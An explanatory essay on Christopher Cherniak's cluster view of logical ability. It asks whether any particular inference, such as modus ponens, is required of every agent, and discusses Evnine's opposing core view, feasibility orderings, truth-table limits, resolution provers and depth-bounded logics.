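# Can an agent lack a particular inference and still reason? The cluster view of logical ability

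## What does it mean to say that logical abilities form a cluster?

People explain much of what others do by their beliefs and desires. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Such explanations assume that the person can reason at least a little, since her belief would not lead her to take an umbrella unless she could work out what the rain would do. An agent here is anything that has beliefs and desires and acts on them. On the cluster view of logical ability, every agent must be able to draw some conclusions from what it believes, but no particular kind of conclusion is required of all agents.

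The philosopher Christopher Cherniak put the view forward in *Feasible Inferences* (1981). He argued that an agent must make some inferences but "can be unable to make any particular one". He also thought that philosophers can establish very little a priori (without observation) about which inferences all agents will be able to make.

Ordinary reasoning is uneven. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a man called Smith who wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty. Smith believes that an open flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has an open flame, whose tip he would not touch. He does not want to die. But the tank is dark inside, so he holds the match near the opening to see better. He has inferred that the match will give him light, but not that it could ignite the gasoline, an inference that was about as easy and mattered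 far more. According to Cherniak, Smith's memory holds the two beliefs under different headings, one for ways of lighting fires and one for ways of seeing in the dark, so looking for light brought only one of them to mind.

Smith only failed to draw a conclusion on one occasion, while the cluster view allows for agents who cannot draw conclusions of that kind at all.

### Implication, inference and ability

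Implication is a relation between statements. Premises imply a conclusion when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false, whether or not anyone has noticed. Inference is the act of coming to believe or accept something on the basis of other things one believes or accepts. Another of Cherniak's characters, Jones, has proved that a = b and that b = c at different stages of a long derivation. Later Jones wonders whether a = c and cannot find out, because Jones does not have both earlier results in mind at once. Those results imply that a = c, but Jones has not inferred it. Cherniak observes that nobody is tempted to say that Jones never believed that a = b.

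An implication does not oblige anyone to make the matching inference. Logicians speak of "rules of inference", but Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, points out that these are patterns of implication and do not directly determine what to believe. The statements "if p then q" and "p" always imply "q". But suppose someone believes that a shop is open and that if it is open its lights are on, then walks past and sees dark windows. The sensible response is to give up one of the two beliefs. Even a conclusion that causes no conflict may not be worth drawing, since a mind has limited room and most of what its beliefs imply is trivial. So an agent can be fully able to reason in a certain pattern and still not draw most of the conclusions that follow by it.

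An ability also differs from any single exercise of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, whereas "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first sentence is true, though, only if she would actually run a six-minute mile under some conditions. An inferential ability is likewise a standing capacity to make inferences of a given form when the premises are in mind and the conclusion would be useful. Smith and Jones presumably have the ability that they failed to use, since either of them would draw the conclusion at once if presented with the two beliefs together.

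An agent can also fail to reach a conclusion because it has lost a premise. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes a Mrs. T, whose memory failed in old age. Shortly before her death she could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was dead, or what dying is. Stich asks the reader to suppose that she had lost only her memories and could still reason as before. If so, she could not conclude that McKinley was dead, because she no longer believed that assassinated people die. The cluster view, by contrast, allows for an agent that has all the premises, has them in mind together and has a use for the conclusion, but still cannot draw it.

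### Five rules of inference

Five simple rules will serve as examples throughout.

| Rule | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction elimination | From "p and q", infer "p" | It is cold and wet. So it is cold. |
| Modus ponens | From "if p then q" and "p", infer "q" | If it rains, the dam will break. It is raining. So the dam will break. |
| Modus tollens | From "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p" | If the neighbour is playing the trumpet, the landlord is angry. The landlord is not angry. So the neighbour is not playing the trumpet. |
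| Disjunctive syllogism | From "p or q" and "not p", infer "q" | The keys are in the coat or in the car. They are not in the coat. So they are in the car. |
| Universal instantiation | From "everything is F", infer that a given thing is F | Everything has a cause. So this fire has a cause. |

These are small steps, and even a textbook argument may take more than one. A reasoner can get from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" by first using universal instantiation to infer "if Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal", and then applying modus ponens. Smith's missed inference about the match has the same form.

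Modus ponens and modus tollens both rest on the logical fact that "if p then q", "p" and "not q" cannot all be true. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) gives this trio as an example of a tacit inconsistency, one in which no two of the statements outright contradict each other. Someone who accepts the conditional can validly infer "q" from "p", and "not p" from "not q". But a particular reasoner may find one of these inferences easy and get stuck on the other, even though both depend on the same logical fact.

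### Why having beliefs seems to need some reasoning

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Belief attribution is the practice of saying what an agent believes, usually to explain or predict what it does. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act rationally given them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. An observer can see a pattern in these actions by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming.

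The pattern depends on Heddy drawing some conclusions from that belief. In Cherniak's dam example, a person is said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they are standing below the dam and would drown if it broke. They do not want to drown. If they never conclude that the dam will break, their beliefs cannot lead them to flee, though they might wander off on a whim. If they made no useful inferences at all, attributing these beliefs and desires to them would give an observer no reason to expect any one action over another, and no behaviour could count against the attribution. Cherniak therefore proposes a minimal inference condition, on which a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear useful given its beliefs and desires.

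The missing step in the dam story is an instance of modus ponens, but the story does not prove that every agent needs modus ponens. A villager might be unable to use modus ponens but able to use modus tollens. If an engineer assures her that the dam will hold, she can conclude that it is not going to rain and hang out her washing. Her belief about rain and the dam then affects what she does, in a way an observer could have predicted. A defender of modus ponens may ask how she got from "it will not rain" to hanging out the washing without relying on another belief, that if it stays dry the washing will dry. This is a fair question, but the defender would have to show that no other kind of reasoning could take her from belief to action, and the dam story alone does not show that.

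### The cluster view and the core view

The cluster view consists of two claims. Let A(x) mean that x is an agent, and let C(x, i) mean that x can make inferences of form i. □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly".

- □∀x (A(x) → ∃i C(x, i)). Necessarily, every agent can make inferences of some form.
- ∀i ◇∃x (A(x) ∧ ¬C(x, i)). For each form of inference, there could be an agent that cannot make inferences of that form.

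The core view holds that at least one particular form is compulsory:

- ∃i □∀x (A(x) → C(x, i)). There is some form of inference such that, necessarily, every agent can make inferences of that form.

The core view denies that each form could be missing. It still implies that every agent must have some logical ability, since an agent that must have modus ponens must have at least one. On the cluster view, logical abilities are like the members of a committee with a quorum. Some members must attend for the meeting to go ahead, but any given member may be absent. On the core view, the committee also has a chair who must attend.

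Evnine (2001) defends the core view against Cherniak in *The Universality of Logic*, arguing that there are "certain logical abilities that any rational creature must have". Candidates include conjunction elimination and modus ponens. Evnine starts from things that a rational creature plausibly does, such as grasping theories and deliberating, and tries to show that nothing could do them without particular logical abilities.

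Cherniak's position is less settled than the contrast suggests. The abstract of *Feasible Inferences* states that an agent may lack any particular inference, and it makes no exceptions. *Minimal Rationality*, published the same year, allows for a possible "core" of obvious inferences and leaves open whether every believer must be able to use modus ponens.

The dispute also depends on how finely one sorts inferences into forms. If each step from particular premises to a particular conclusion counted as a separate form, the cluster view would be nearly trivial, because everyone is unable to make some inferences. If all reasoning counted as one form, the view would contradict itself, because an agent would need that form and also be able to lack it. The interesting cases lie in between, at about the level of the five rules.

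### A count with five rules

An agent may lack any one form of inference, but it doesn't follow that it may lack any combination of them. Evnine takes Cherniak's position to allow a creature that can do advanced logic but cannot infer "A" from "A and B", because its feasibility ordering (the ranking of inferences by how hard they are for it) is the reverse of a human's. The two formulas above require only that some possible agent lack conjunction elimination, and that agent might have every other simple ability.

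If the five rules were the only inferences there are, and an agent either had or lacked each one, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles of ability, from none of the rules to all five. How many of these profiles an agent could have depends on what agenthood requires.

| What an agent must have | Profiles that pass | Compulsory rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rule, no matter which | 32 − 1 = 31 | None |
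| At least two rules, no matter which | 32 − 1 − 5 = 26 | None |
| At least three rules, no matter which | 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 | None |
| Modus ponens or modus tollens, or both | 32 − 8 = 24 | None |
| Modus ponens | 2⁴ = 16 | Modus ponens |

Only requiring modus ponens conflicts with the cluster view, because it makes one particular rule necessary. If an agent instead needs any two rules, it can lack any one of them, but it can't lack four at once. If it needs modus ponens or modus tollens, it can lack either one as long as it has the other.

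The number 16 appears twice, so the core view is not simply more demanding than the cluster view. Someone who thinks that an agent needs any three rules requires a good deal of logic and still accepts the cluster view. Someone who thinks that modus ponens is compulsory would count an agent with only modus ponens as a reasoner, but not an agent with the other four rules. Cherniak does not say how many inferences are enough, and calls the minimal inference condition "combinatorially vague".

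The count of 32 profiles artificially treats the five abilities as independent. If a reasoner with some of the rules can always work out another, then no reasoner could have some of those profiles.

### Two senses of "cluster"

Cherniak uses "cluster" to describe what it takes to be an agent. He calls belief a cluster concept and contrasts it with concepts like bachelor and prime number, which have a single defining criterion. Many different sets of inferences can qualify a creature as a believer, much as many different sets of members can make up a quorum.

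In psychology, "cluster" would more naturally suggest a statistical pattern. A researcher might test a thousand people on the five rules and find that those who do well with one tend to do well with the rest. The presence or absence of such a pattern would not settle whether any particular rule is compulsory for reasoning. Even if everyone in the sample who had one rule had all five, an agent with only four could still reason. And if the abilities showed no pattern across the population, some untested rule might still be compulsory.

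Evidence about which logical abilities actual reasoners have or lack can help show what agenthood requires. If researchers find even one agent that has beliefs but cannot use modus tollens, then agenthood does not require modus tollens, because whatever is actual is possible. A survey in which every participant uses modus tollens proves much less, since an agent without it might still be possible.

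## Why must an agent make some inferences but not all of them?

Cherniak's argument starts from the fact that people can often predict what others will do. *Minimal Rationality* uses an example from the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia". Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire" while he watches. The opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Few people would have thought of this plan, but anyone who hears it can predict what she will do. She wants to keep the photograph, and she believes that smoke means fire and that fire would destroy it. Pedestrians rely on a similar prediction whenever they step onto a crossing in front of a car.

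Holmes's plan works only if his opponent draws some conclusions from what she believes. Cherniak asks how much an agent must infer for such predictions to be possible. He argues that the agent must make some inferences but need not make every one that would be useful.

### Why "none" is too little

According to what Cherniak calls the assent theory, an agent believes all and only the statements it would affirm. Bertrand Russell held a version in which believing a proposition means having it in mind with a feeling of assent. The theory fits the idea that people are the final authority on their own beliefs, but it does not connect beliefs with one another or with action. Holmes's opponent could affirm that there is smoke, that smoke means fire and that fire would destroy the photograph, and then stay in her chair. She could also affirm that there is no fire. Holmes could predict only what she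 would say if he asked her.

Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some inferences and get rid of some inconsistencies. If a person's beliefs could contain any number of contradictions, Holmes's opponent might also believe the opposite of whatever he attributed to her, and act on that.

This shows that beliefs without inference would be useless to an observer. They would also be useless to the believer. If the person standing below the dam never drew any conclusion from anything, "if it rains, the dam will break" could never be their reason for running, or for doing anything else except saying yes when asked. Anyone who expects beliefs to explain action therefore has good reason to deny that this person has any. Someone who thinks belief is only a feeling of assent can accept that a belief may be useless to everyone, and Cherniak's argument gives them little reason to change their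 mind.

### Why "all" is too much

The most demanding ideal is deductive closure, on which an agent believes everything that its beliefs imply. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is cheese", and infinitely many other statements, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. Yet standard systems of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, describe agents who meet this ideal. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) presents the problem as one of balance. A realistic model should not have agents derive more than their time and attention allow, but it should have them derive what anyone could reasonably expect of them.

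Cherniak also considers a weaker ideal, on which an agent makes every sound inference that appears useful given its beliefs and desires. This ideal does not require the inference about cheese, but he thinks it is still far too strong. People do not hold one another to it. When Cherniak was writing, many mathematicians had wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. None of them had found out, and nobody concluded that they did not accept the axioms.

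If people held one another to ideal rationality, nobody would count as having beliefs, because much of mathematics would be trivial for any creature that met that standard, and no person does. Hoek points out in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who falls short of ideal rationality, and that an ideally rational agent would know how to solve a scrambled Rubik's cube as soon as it saw one. Cherniak adds that it would be irrational for a finite creature even to try to meet the ideal. For example, a person who stood below the dam working out every useful consequence of the rain would drown.

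Cherniak suspects that the ideal looks plausible because people confuse the claim that a believer must be consistent to some degree with the claim that it must be perfectly consistent. Donald Davidson and W. V. Quine, who both wrote on how to interpret what other people say, saw that the first claim is true, but Cherniak thinks they then often wrote as if the second were true too.

### How 138 statements defeat an ideal computer

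Perfect consistency is also out of reach, and Cherniak calculated how quickly the task of checking for it grows. Suppose that someone's beliefs combine simple statements, such as "it is raining" and "the dam is old", each of which could be true or false whatever the others are. The beliefs are consistent if at least one way of assigning "true" and "false" to the simple statements makes all the beliefs true. A truth table gives each assignment its own row. One simple statement needs two rows, two need four, and *n* need 2ⁿ. To show by this method that the beliefs are inconsistent, a reasoner has to check every row.

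In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. The calculation below uses round figures.

- A proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across and light travels 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, so each row takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.
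- Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which is enough time for about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows.
- A table for 137 statements has 2¹³⁷ rows, or about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would just finish.
- A table for 138 statements has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows, so it would not.

A computer a million times faster could manage only about twenty more statements, because each new statement doubles the work.

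The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a similar result for 140 beliefs, but mistakenly describes the 43-digit total as the number of pairs of beliefs to check. The total is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of rows in the truth table. There are only 9,730 pairs, which would be easy to check, but checking them would miss tacit inconsistencies that arise only among three or more beliefs.

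Cherniak's figure applies only to truth tables, and other methods are sometimes much quicker. For example, if a person believes 138 simple statements, with no "not" or "if" in any of them, they could obviously all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no method is quick in every case, because for any method there are sets of beliefs on which the work grows faster than any fixed power of their size. The case against "all" does not depend on that conjecture, since the Goldbach and Rubik's cube examples already show that people have beliefs without drawing every useful conclusion from them.

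### Choosing an inference and carrying it out

Having ruled out "none" and "all", Cherniak concludes that an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that appear appropriate to it. An action appears appropriate if the agent's beliefs imply that it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Cherniak treats inferring as a kind of action, so the minimal inference condition is a special case of this requirement. The inferences need not be in words. When a child too young to speak acts on its beliefs and desires, Cherniak counts this as concluding that the action is desirable.

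Cherniak divides the condition into two requirements. An agent must choose some useful inferences to attempt, and it must succeed in carrying some of them out. The person below the dam might stay put because they never wonder whether the dam will break, or because they wonder anxiously but can't work it out. A total failure of either kind would rule out having beliefs. Cherniak imagines someone who only infers "p and p" from "p", then "p and p and p", and so on. These inferences are sound, but he denies that such a person has beliefs, because none of the conclusions could help with anything.

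An agent cannot always choose its inferences by reasoning about which ones to make, because it would first have to choose the inferences to use in that reasoning, and so on without end. Cherniak suggests that the choice usually comes from mechanisms that involve no reasoning, some learned and some produced by natural selection.

The condition is too weak on its own, because a creature that moved at random would eventually do some of the things that suit any set of beliefs and desires. It would run away from the dam, but also towards it. Cherniak therefore adds that an agent must refrain from enough of the actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires, and he puts a similar limit on inferences. A lucky run of sensible behaviour is not enough either, because it also matters what the agent would do in other circumstances.

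### What an agent ought to infer

An agent can meet the minimal inference condition and still reason badly. Cherniak's standard for reasoning well, which he calls pragmatic rationality, is that an agent makes all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for it and appear useful. Someone like Jones, who overlooks a conclusion that follows from two results in a long proof, should have drawn it but still believes both results.

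| Standard | Inferences it calls for | The person below the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Every sound inference | Infers that the dam will break, and infinitely many trivialities |
| Ideal inference condition | Every sound inference that appears useful | Works out the best escape route, however hard the problem |
| Pragmatic rationality | Every sound inference that appears useful and is feasible | Infers that the dam will break, and whatever else they can work out that helps them escape |
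| Minimal inference condition | Some of the sound inferences that appear useful | May miss the danger, but draws useful conclusions elsewhere |
| Assent theory | None | Agrees that it is raining, and need not infer anything |

Philosophers disagree about how much reasoning people ought to do. Kukla (1991), in *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth*, starts from the requirement that people give up incoherent beliefs once they know about them. This requirement gives no reason to criticise someone who refuses to look for incoherence, or to deliberate at all. Kukla rejects several stronger requirements and finds no good argument against "logical sloth". Cherniak's pragmatic standard is stricter and requires people to look for incoherence whenever looking is feasible and seems likely to serve their desires. But even if sloth is a fault, a slothful person can still have beliefs.

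### Does the argument support a threshold, a core or a cluster?

The minimal inference condition requires an agent to make some inferences but doesn't specify which, so belief becomes a cluster concept with a vague boundary. Cherniak thinks a vague standard can still be useful, just as someone can warn a guest not to sit on a fragile antique chair without measuring how much weight it will bear. Dennett objects that any standard short of perfection would be arbitrary, and Cherniak replies that the particular reasoner's psychology helps to determine the standard.

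Ruling out "none" and "all" leaves open whether any particular inference is compulsory. Requiring any two of the five rules would avoid both extremes, and so would requiring modus ponens, but only the second requirement makes a particular inference compulsory. The argument shows that every agent must make some inference, but this does not imply that there is one inference every agent must make, just as "everyone has a mother" does not imply that one woman is everyone's mother.

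The case against requiring all inferences shows that an agent can lack the hard ones. A person can have beliefs without settling Goldbach's conjecture, for example. On the cluster view, an agent can also lack an easy inference, such as the one from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold", and Cherniak needs a further argument for that. The case for a fixed threshold is also incomplete. Attributing beliefs to a creature might become more useful as the creature makes more inferences, with no fixed minimum, and Cherniak himself says that people generally apply the minimal conditions probabilistically.

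This gap helps explain why *Minimal Rationality* allows for a possible core while the abstract of *Feasible Inferences* makes no exceptions. Cherniak probably hadn't changed his mind between the two, since he had read drafts of *Feasible Inferences* to audiences in 1976 and 1978, and *Minimal Rationality* cites it as forthcoming just before setting aside the question of modus ponens. It is more natural to read *Minimal Rationality* as postponing a question that *Feasible Inferences* answers. Even so, the abstract says only that logical competence "seems" to have a cluster structure.

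A defender of a core who required every believer to draw all the easy conclusions would risk requiring nearly all inferences, as Hoek explains. Joe believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each, but he has not worked out that it holds 156 eggs. Adding twelve to a running total is easy, and twelve such additions would take him from 12 to 156. If Joe had to draw every easy conclusion, and then every easy conclusion from those, he would have to believe a great many remote consequences of his beliefs. The core view, however, requires only that agents be *able* to make a certain inference, and Joe can be able to add twelve without doing it every time he could.

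Hoek's own solution is to require only steps that take no effort, such as conjunction elimination. Anyone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped believes that tigers are striped, and repeating the step never leads beyond the parts of the original belief. But Hoek doubts whether this counts as an inference, since it may only repeat what the person already believed. If so, conjunction elimination is a poor example of a compulsory inference, because anyone who believes a conjunction would already believe its parts without needing to infer them.

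### Is the condition too permissive?

The philosopher Anthony Appiah, reviewing Cherniak's book in 1990, asked whether its constraints were "sufficiently rich to characterize agency at all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with an agent that removes a few of its inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays. This agent meets the minimal consistency condition, which requires only that it sometimes eliminate some inconsistencies, yet something seems badly wrong with it as a reasoner.

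Cherniak can reply that he claims only that his conditions are necessary for having beliefs, not that they are sufficient. The Tuesday reasoner passes one test but may fail others, including the requirement to avoid enough inappropriate actions. This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Appiah's question because it leaves out what else an agent needs.

A fuller reply draws on psychology. An observer who knows which inferences a person finds easy can expect the person to make those more often than the hard ones, and can expect more still after learning what the person has in mind. Someone who has in mind both that their trumpet playing always angers the landlord and that they are now playing should infer that they are angering the landlord. Failing to do so counts against them far more than failing to connect two beliefs they have not yet brought together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy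 questions whether this reply is enough, since people differ. If an inference is obvious to Alice but not to a typical human, it is unclear whether she must make it. Cherniak can say that Alice's own psychology sets the standard for her. But then the Tuesday reasoner's psychology presumably sets its standard too, and reasoning once a week may be all that is feasible for it.

Appiah's worry does not favour a core over a cluster. If the condition is too weak, requiring some particular inference would strengthen it, but so would requiring more inferences without specifying which.

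Someone who wants richer constraints could instead return to the ideal conditions and treat them as an approximation, much as introductory physics leaves out friction. Whether this works depends on what the idealisation leaves out. A physicist can add friction later and get a more accurate version of the same theory. Cherniak thinks that ideal rationality is often less like the ideal gas laws than like the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. A reasoner with unlimited powers finds no inference harder than any other, so it never has to choose which ones to make. Adding a few random errors to such a reasoner would not make it resemble a human being, because it would go wrong on "it is cold and wet, so it is cold" as often as on Goldbach's conjecture.

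## Is there one order of difficulty for all reasoners?

If a believer can be less than perfectly rational, something must determine how rational they have to be. Suppose a philosopher claims that anyone with a given belief must also believe some particular consequences of it, but not all of them. In his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*, Dennett asked what could justify choosing one set of consequences over another, whether for a single person, for earthlings or for ten-year-old girls.

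Cherniak replies that the reasoner's own psychology determines the order of difficulty. He relies on what he calls a theory of feasible inferences, the rough knowledge people already have of which inferences others find easy. This theory provides the feasibility ordering for a given kind of reasoner. For example, most people can easily get from "if it rains, the dam will break" to "if the dam does not break, it is not raining". Cherniak expects them to find it much harder to get from "there is something such that, if it is F, everything is G" (∃x∀y(Fx → Gy)) to "if everything is F, everything is G" (∀xFx → ∀xGx).

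The second inference is hard in symbols but much easier with a familiar subject. Suppose one shareholder's signature would bind all the shareholders. Then if all of them sign, all of them are bound. This inference has the same logical form as Cherniak's hard example, and most readers will see at once that it is valid. So even for one reasoner, a ranking of logical forms is only a rough guide to difficulty.

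Memory also affects difficulty, as Smith's trouble with the match and the gasoline shows. Cherniak adds that we can easily imagine believers whose memories work differently from ours and who might have different troubles.

Cherniak's reply gives Dennett a standard for humans, but that standard may not apply to other agents. According to the abstract of *Feasible Inferences*, very little of the theory that fits a typical human can be shown a priori to apply to all agents. A small part of the human order of difficulty may still be universal, and all actual agents may happen to share the rest, perhaps because natural selection shaped them in similar ways.

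### What a shared order would prove

A universal order of difficulty would help the core view. Cherniak's case against "none" left open whether any particular inference is compulsory. An inference that was easiest for everyone would be. Call it e, and suppose that anyone who can make inferences of any form can make e:

- ∃e □∀x∀i (C(x, i) → C(x, e))

Every agent can make inferences of some form. If no agent could do so without being able to make e, then every agent could make e, and e would be compulsory. The rest of the order could still vary between reasoners. For example, modus tollens could be harder than disjunctive syllogism for some reasoners and easier for others.

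### Are hard inferences chains of easy ones?

The main argument for a single order of difficulty is that hard inferences are chains of easy ones. A long proof consists of short steps, so it seems that anyone who can complete the proof must be able to do each step. On this argument, no creature could do advanced logic but be unable to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet".

An example from *Intuitions for inferences* (Dogramaci 2012) shows the problem with this. All dolphins are mammals, and all mammals are born live (ignoring platypuses), so all dolphins are born live. A textbook might prove this as follows, with *a* standing for any individual thing.

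1. Anything that is a dolphin is a mammal. (Premise)
2. Anything that is a mammal is born live. (Premise)
3. If a is a dolphin, a is a mammal. (Universal instantiation, from 1)
4. If a is a mammal, a is born live. (Universal instantiation, from 2)
5. Suppose that a is a dolphin.
6. Then a is a mammal. (Modus ponens, from 3 and 5)
7. So a is born live. (Modus ponens, from 4 and 6)
8. So if a is a dolphin, a is born live. (Dropping the supposition)
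9. Anything that is a dolphin is born live. (Because a could be anything)

Few people think of anything like lines 3 to 8. Dogramaci says that he infers the conclusion immediately, without first forming any other new belief. The proof shows that the conclusion can be reached in small steps, but a reasoner who reaches it may not have taken those steps and may even be unable to take them.

A reasoner could therefore have different basic steps from those in the textbook. It might infer "all As are Cs" directly from "all As are Bs" and "all Bs are Cs", yet have no general ability to use modus ponens. The claim that such a reasoner must be using modus ponens implicitly may be true of humans, but it is a hypothesis about how human minds work and would need evidence.

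A reasoner could also rely on stored results. Joe could work out how many eggs are in his thirteen cartons by adding twelve repeatedly. But if he has memorised the multiplication table up to thirteen, he can go straight to 156, even if he has forgotten how to add. A defender of the chain argument may say that Joe still needs modus ponens to get from "if there are thirteen dozen, there are 156" and "there are thirteen dozen" to "there are 156". That would be right if he had memorised the conditional as a premise. But he could instead have a habit of moving from the belief that there are thirteen dozen to the belief that there are 156, and then he would have no conditional to apply modus ponens to.

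Truth tables give a clearer case because the work is easy to count. A reasoner could test every inference by writing out the whole table and looking for a row in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The number of rows depends only on how many simple statements the inference contains. The table below compares three valid inferences. The second is related to Peirce's law, which Dogramaci gives as an example of an axiom that is not obvious.

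| Inference | Rows in the truth table | Steps in a textbook proof |
|---|---|---|
| From "p and q" to "p" | 4 | 1 |
| From "if (if p then q), then p" to "p" | 4 | About 6, including two suppositions |
| From a conjunction of twenty statements to the first of them | 1,048,576 | At most 19, all of them trivial |

Truth tables treat "if p then q" as false only when "p" is true and "q" is false. If "p" were false, "if p then q" would be true, and the premise of the second inference would be false. So "p" is true whenever that premise is true. Most people have to think about this inference for a while, but they can easily pick one item out of a list of twenty. The table-checker has to do 262,144 times as much work for the list as for the second inference.

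The table-checker can still get "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", so it does not lack conjunction elimination. The example shows only that two competent reasoners can rank the same inferences in opposite orders of difficulty. The table-checker's method also contains smaller steps, such as going from "'p' is true" and "'q' is false" to "'p and q' is false". If these steps count as inferences, they are different from the ones in the textbook proofs; otherwise, the table-checker reaches hard conclusions without a chain of inferences.

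The chain argument supports a weaker claim. If a particular reasoner can reach a conclusion only by taking certain steps, it must be able to take those steps. That gives each reasoner its own order of difficulty, but not one that all reasoners share.

### An easy step that a theorem prover never takes

Computers have long proved theorems by resolution, a method J. A. Robinson published in 1965. A resolution prover first rewrites every statement as one or more clauses. A clause is a simple statement, the denial of one, or several of these joined by "or". "If p then q" becomes "not p or q", and "p and q" becomes two clauses, "p" and "q".

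The prover then uses a single rule. When one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, it drops that pair and joins whatever is left. This rule covers modus ponens ("not p or q" and "p" give "q"), modus tollens ("not p or q" and "not q" give "not p") and disjunctive syllogism ("p or q" and "not p" give "q").

To test whether a conclusion follows, the prover adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the premise is "p" and the conclusion is "p or q". Denying "p or q" means that neither is true, which gives two clauses, "not p" and "not q".

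1. p (Premise)
2. not p (From the denial of "p or q")
3. not q (From the denial of "p or q")
4. Contradiction (From 1 and 2)

The denial is inconsistent with the premise, so "p or q" follows from "p". Yet "p or q" is not on any line of the proof. The prover could not have derived it from "p" as a step, because its rule only joins pieces of clauses it already has, and "q" is not among them. For arguments built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", resolution finds a contradiction whenever there is one, so with enough time it can establish every valid argument of this kind, including very hard ones, without taking the easy step from "p" to "p or q".

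The prover lacks the step from "p" to "p or q", but it may still make the inference. If it adds "p or q" to the statements it accepts after passing the test, it has accepted one thing on the basis of another, which is an inference. So the example refutes the assumption that reasoners make hard inferences by way of easy ones, but it doesn't show that a reasoner can be good at the hard ones and unable to make the easy ones.

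The prover is a better case if it has no conclusions to test and simply applies its rule to the clauses it has, adding the results to them. It can then carry out long chains of modus ponens and modus tollens, but it can never go from "p" to "p or q". It can sometimes do without that inference. Suppose it is given "if there is a fire or a flood, leave the building" and "there is a fire". It can't derive "there is a fire or a flood", but it has already turned the instruction into two clauses, "not fire, or leave" and "not flood, or leave", and the first of these together with "fire" gives "leave". A resolution prover is not an agent, since it has no desires, but an agent that reasoned in this way could still get out of the building without the missing inference.

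### Could an ordering be the exact reverse of the human one?

Evnine's example of a creature whose feasibility ordering reverses the human one cannot be taken quite literally. For any inference, infinitely many others are harder for humans, so in a reversed ordering every inference would have infinitely many easier ones.

Suppose that time measures difficulty, and that a creature with the complete reverse of the human ordering takes one minute to make some inference. It would have to be able to make infinitely many others in less than a minute each, including some whose conclusions would take it a century to state. No finite creature could do that, so we can show a priori that no finite reasoner has this ordering. Cherniak's claim allows for this, because he says only that very little of the human theory can be shown a priori to apply to all agents.

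The argument shows only that nearly all inferences must be too long for any finite creature. It does not identify an inference that every creature must find easy, and the cluster view does not require a complete reversal of the order of difficulty.

### Counting suppositions, costs and things to remember

Several logicians and economists have tried to say what makes an inference difficult. Dogramaci shows that the obvious measure, the number of steps in the shortest proof, works badly. According to the pigeonhole principle, if there are more letters than pigeonholes and every letter is in a pigeonhole, at least one pigeonhole holds more than one letter. This is obvious, but its shortest proof from the axioms of set theory is moderately long. By contrast, the assumption that every condition picks out a set leads to a contradiction in very few steps. It implies that there is a set of all sets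 that are not members of themselves, and that set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Yet most people do not see the contradiction until someone points it out.

The logician Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues use a series of depth-bounded logics to measure difficulty by how deeply suppositions are nested instead of by the number of steps. At depth zero, a reasoner uses only the information it actually has, and it can apply conjunction elimination, modus ponens, modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism any number of times. At depth one, if it doesn't know whether a statement is true, it can also suppose that the statement is true, then that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. At depth two, it can make one such split inside another.

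A puzzle that Hoek discusses shows how much difference one supposition can make. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Toplak and Stanovich, 86% of participants said it was impossible to tell, but the answer is yes. If Kate is married, then Jack is looking at a married person. If she is unmarried, then she is looking at George, who is married. A reasoner can reach this conclusion at depth one but not at depth zero.

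At any fixed depth, the time a computer needs to decide whether a conclusion follows grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Every valid inference that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if" appears at some depth. D'Agostino and colleagues intend the series for any reasoner with limited resources, not just humans. But depth measures difficulty only for reasoners that use these rules. Inferring one of twenty given statements has depth zero, yet the table-checker still needs more than a million rows to do it.

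In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (2021), Solaki, Berto and Smets build on psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In their model of slow thinking, an agent has limited resources, and applying a rule uses up some of them. As an invented example, suppose the agent has ten units, modus ponens takes two and modus tollens takes five. The agent can then use modus ponens five times or modus tollens twice before it has to stop.

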